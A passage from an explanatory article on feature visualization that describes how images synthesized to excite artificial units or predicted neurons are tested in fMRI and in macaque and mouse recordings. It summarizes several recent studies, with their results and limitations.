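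An incoherent set of pictures may mean that the researcher chose an awkward unit, not that the network lacks clear features. Studying a different unit sometimes solves the problem. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* grouped images by the pattern of activity they produced across many neurons, and used the groups to define directions in activation space. These directions scored higher than individual neurons on the paper's automatic measure of interpretability. The improvement was at least as large in recordings from 449 sites in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques viewing 1,379 images of faces and other objects.

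### Testing the images on brains

Neuroscientists also use synthesized images to study real neurons, where the test is much stricter than in an artificial network. Researchers can't calculate gradients through a brain, so they usually train a network to predict its responses, optimize images for that network, and then show the images to the person or animal. An image that only exploits a flaw in the predictive network should fail to activate the real neurons, because the brain is unlikely to have the same flaw. When the target is an artificial unit, the search has already optimized the unit's activation, so measuring it mostly confirms that the search worked.

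Shinkle and Lescroart (*Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, 2025) did this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. They used recordings from six people who had watched two hours of film clips. They ran the same clips through Inception V3, an ImageNet classifier, and reduced its activations to about 78,000 numbers per frame. For each voxel, a small block of brain tissue, they fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to predict the voxel's response.

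They then used the Fourier method to make images for five regions of the visual cortex. They first subtracted the average weights for all five to bring out what was distinctive about each region. The images for the fusiform face area (FFA) contained parts of faces, and those for the retrosplenial complex (RSC) looked like scenes. Because of the subtraction, the FFA images show what distinguishes that region from the other four and leave out anything that excites all five.

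Finally, the researchers showed the images to people in a scanner. In one experiment, each person saw images made from their own data, and in another, four people saw images based on the average responses of four others. The table shows whether a region responded significantly more to the images made for it than to those made for the other regions.

| Region | Usually responds to | Person 1 | Person 2 | Four new people |
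|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Simple visual patterns | No | No | Yes |
| Lateral occipital area (LO) | Objects | No | No | No |
| Fusiform face area (FFA) | Faces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extrastriate body area (EBA) | Bodies | Yes | No | Yes |
| Retrosplenial complex (RSC) | Scenes | Yes | No | No |

Both people responded more strongly to the matching images in four of the five regions, but many of the differences weren't significant. The result is convincing for the FFA and mixed elsewhere. Success with new people is especially useful because it means the images didn't depend on peculiarities of the brains used to make them. The comparison was only between sets of synthesized images, so it doesn't show whether they excite the FFA as much as an ordinary photograph of a face would. The researchers also judged by eye what the images showed.

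Synthesized images can also be used in fMRI to match a network's layers to brain regions. Peng, Norman and colleagues (2025) did this for Inception-V1 in *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain*. Natural images make the matching difficult because two photographs that have similar representations in one layer usually have similar representations in the next. The researchers therefore optimized 16 images so that the pattern of similarities among them differed as much as possible from layer to layer. When 30 people viewed the images, most layers matched limited areas of the cortex, and these areas overlapped less than they did with natural images.

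Recordings from neurons allow a more exact comparison between prediction and result. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) altered images to push neural activity in chosen directions in the inferotemporal cortex of three monkeys. The altered images generally had the intended effect, but the model overestimated its size and precision. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because an optimizer tends to select images for which the model's prediction is too high.

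Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, measured a similar shortfall while looking for the full variety of images that excite a neuron. They recorded a mouse's responses to 5,100 photographs, trained a model overnight, and synthesized 20 images per neuron that were as different from each other as possible. The model predicted that each would produce at least 85% of the response to the single best image. When the researchers showed the images to the same neurons, they produced an average of 75% of that response, across 500 neurons in eight mice. Images that differed from the best one by the same amount, but in random ways, produced much weaker responses.

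Many of the neurons needed a fixed pattern in one part of their field of view but accepted almost any piece of a particular texture in the other part. A single best image would show only one piece of the texture, so a viewer would have no reason to think that another piece would work as well. Natural examples would rarely have helped. The model predicted that only 0.006% of 41 million patches from photographs would reach 85% of the best response, although those few looked much like the synthesized images.

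Images can also be synthesised without a predictive model. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) showed images to macaques for a tenth of a second each and used the firing rate at one recording site as the score. An evolutionary search then proposed new images. They ran the search with two generators at once. BigGAN produces whole objects, while DeePSim, the kind of generator Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016, mostly produces textures.

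At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the search with BigGAN ended with a bird-like animal on grass, and the search with DeePSim ended with a brown curved surface. The two images made the site fire about equally. The site seems to have responded mainly to the curve of the bird's neck, but someone who saw only BigGAN's image would probably have said that it detects birds. A poor result can also come from a generator that doesn't suit the neuron. In the primary visual cortex (V1), where neurons respond to simpler features, DeePSim succeeded in all ten sessions and BigGAN in none.

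Wang and Ponce argue that the two pictures for a site usually share a local feature. To test this, they mapped which parts of each image best predicted the site's firing. The median correlation between the two maps was 0.13 for images from the same site and 0.004 for images from different sites. The difference is statistically clear, but 0.13 is weak, and some sites may respond to several unrelated things.

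Experiments on neurons can also show how serious the theorem's worst case is. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026) modelled neurons in macaque V1 and V4, a later visual area, and looked for the images that excited each neuron most and least. Many neurons fired steadily even when the screen was grey. One feature raised their activity and a different one lowered it, so a picture of the maximum alone would have left out the feature that lowered it.

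Between the two extremes, these neurons' activity changed roughly in proportion to how similar an image was to each. The theorem shows that the extremes alone don't imply this, but where it is true, the two extreme images together help predict responses to ordinary images. Karantzas and colleagues relied largely on their models' predictions, and the models predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well enough to include. The study also concentrated on neurons with graded responses to most images. A neuron that barely responds until an image is very close to the one that excites it most behaves more like x⁴, and that image would be little help in predicting its other responses.
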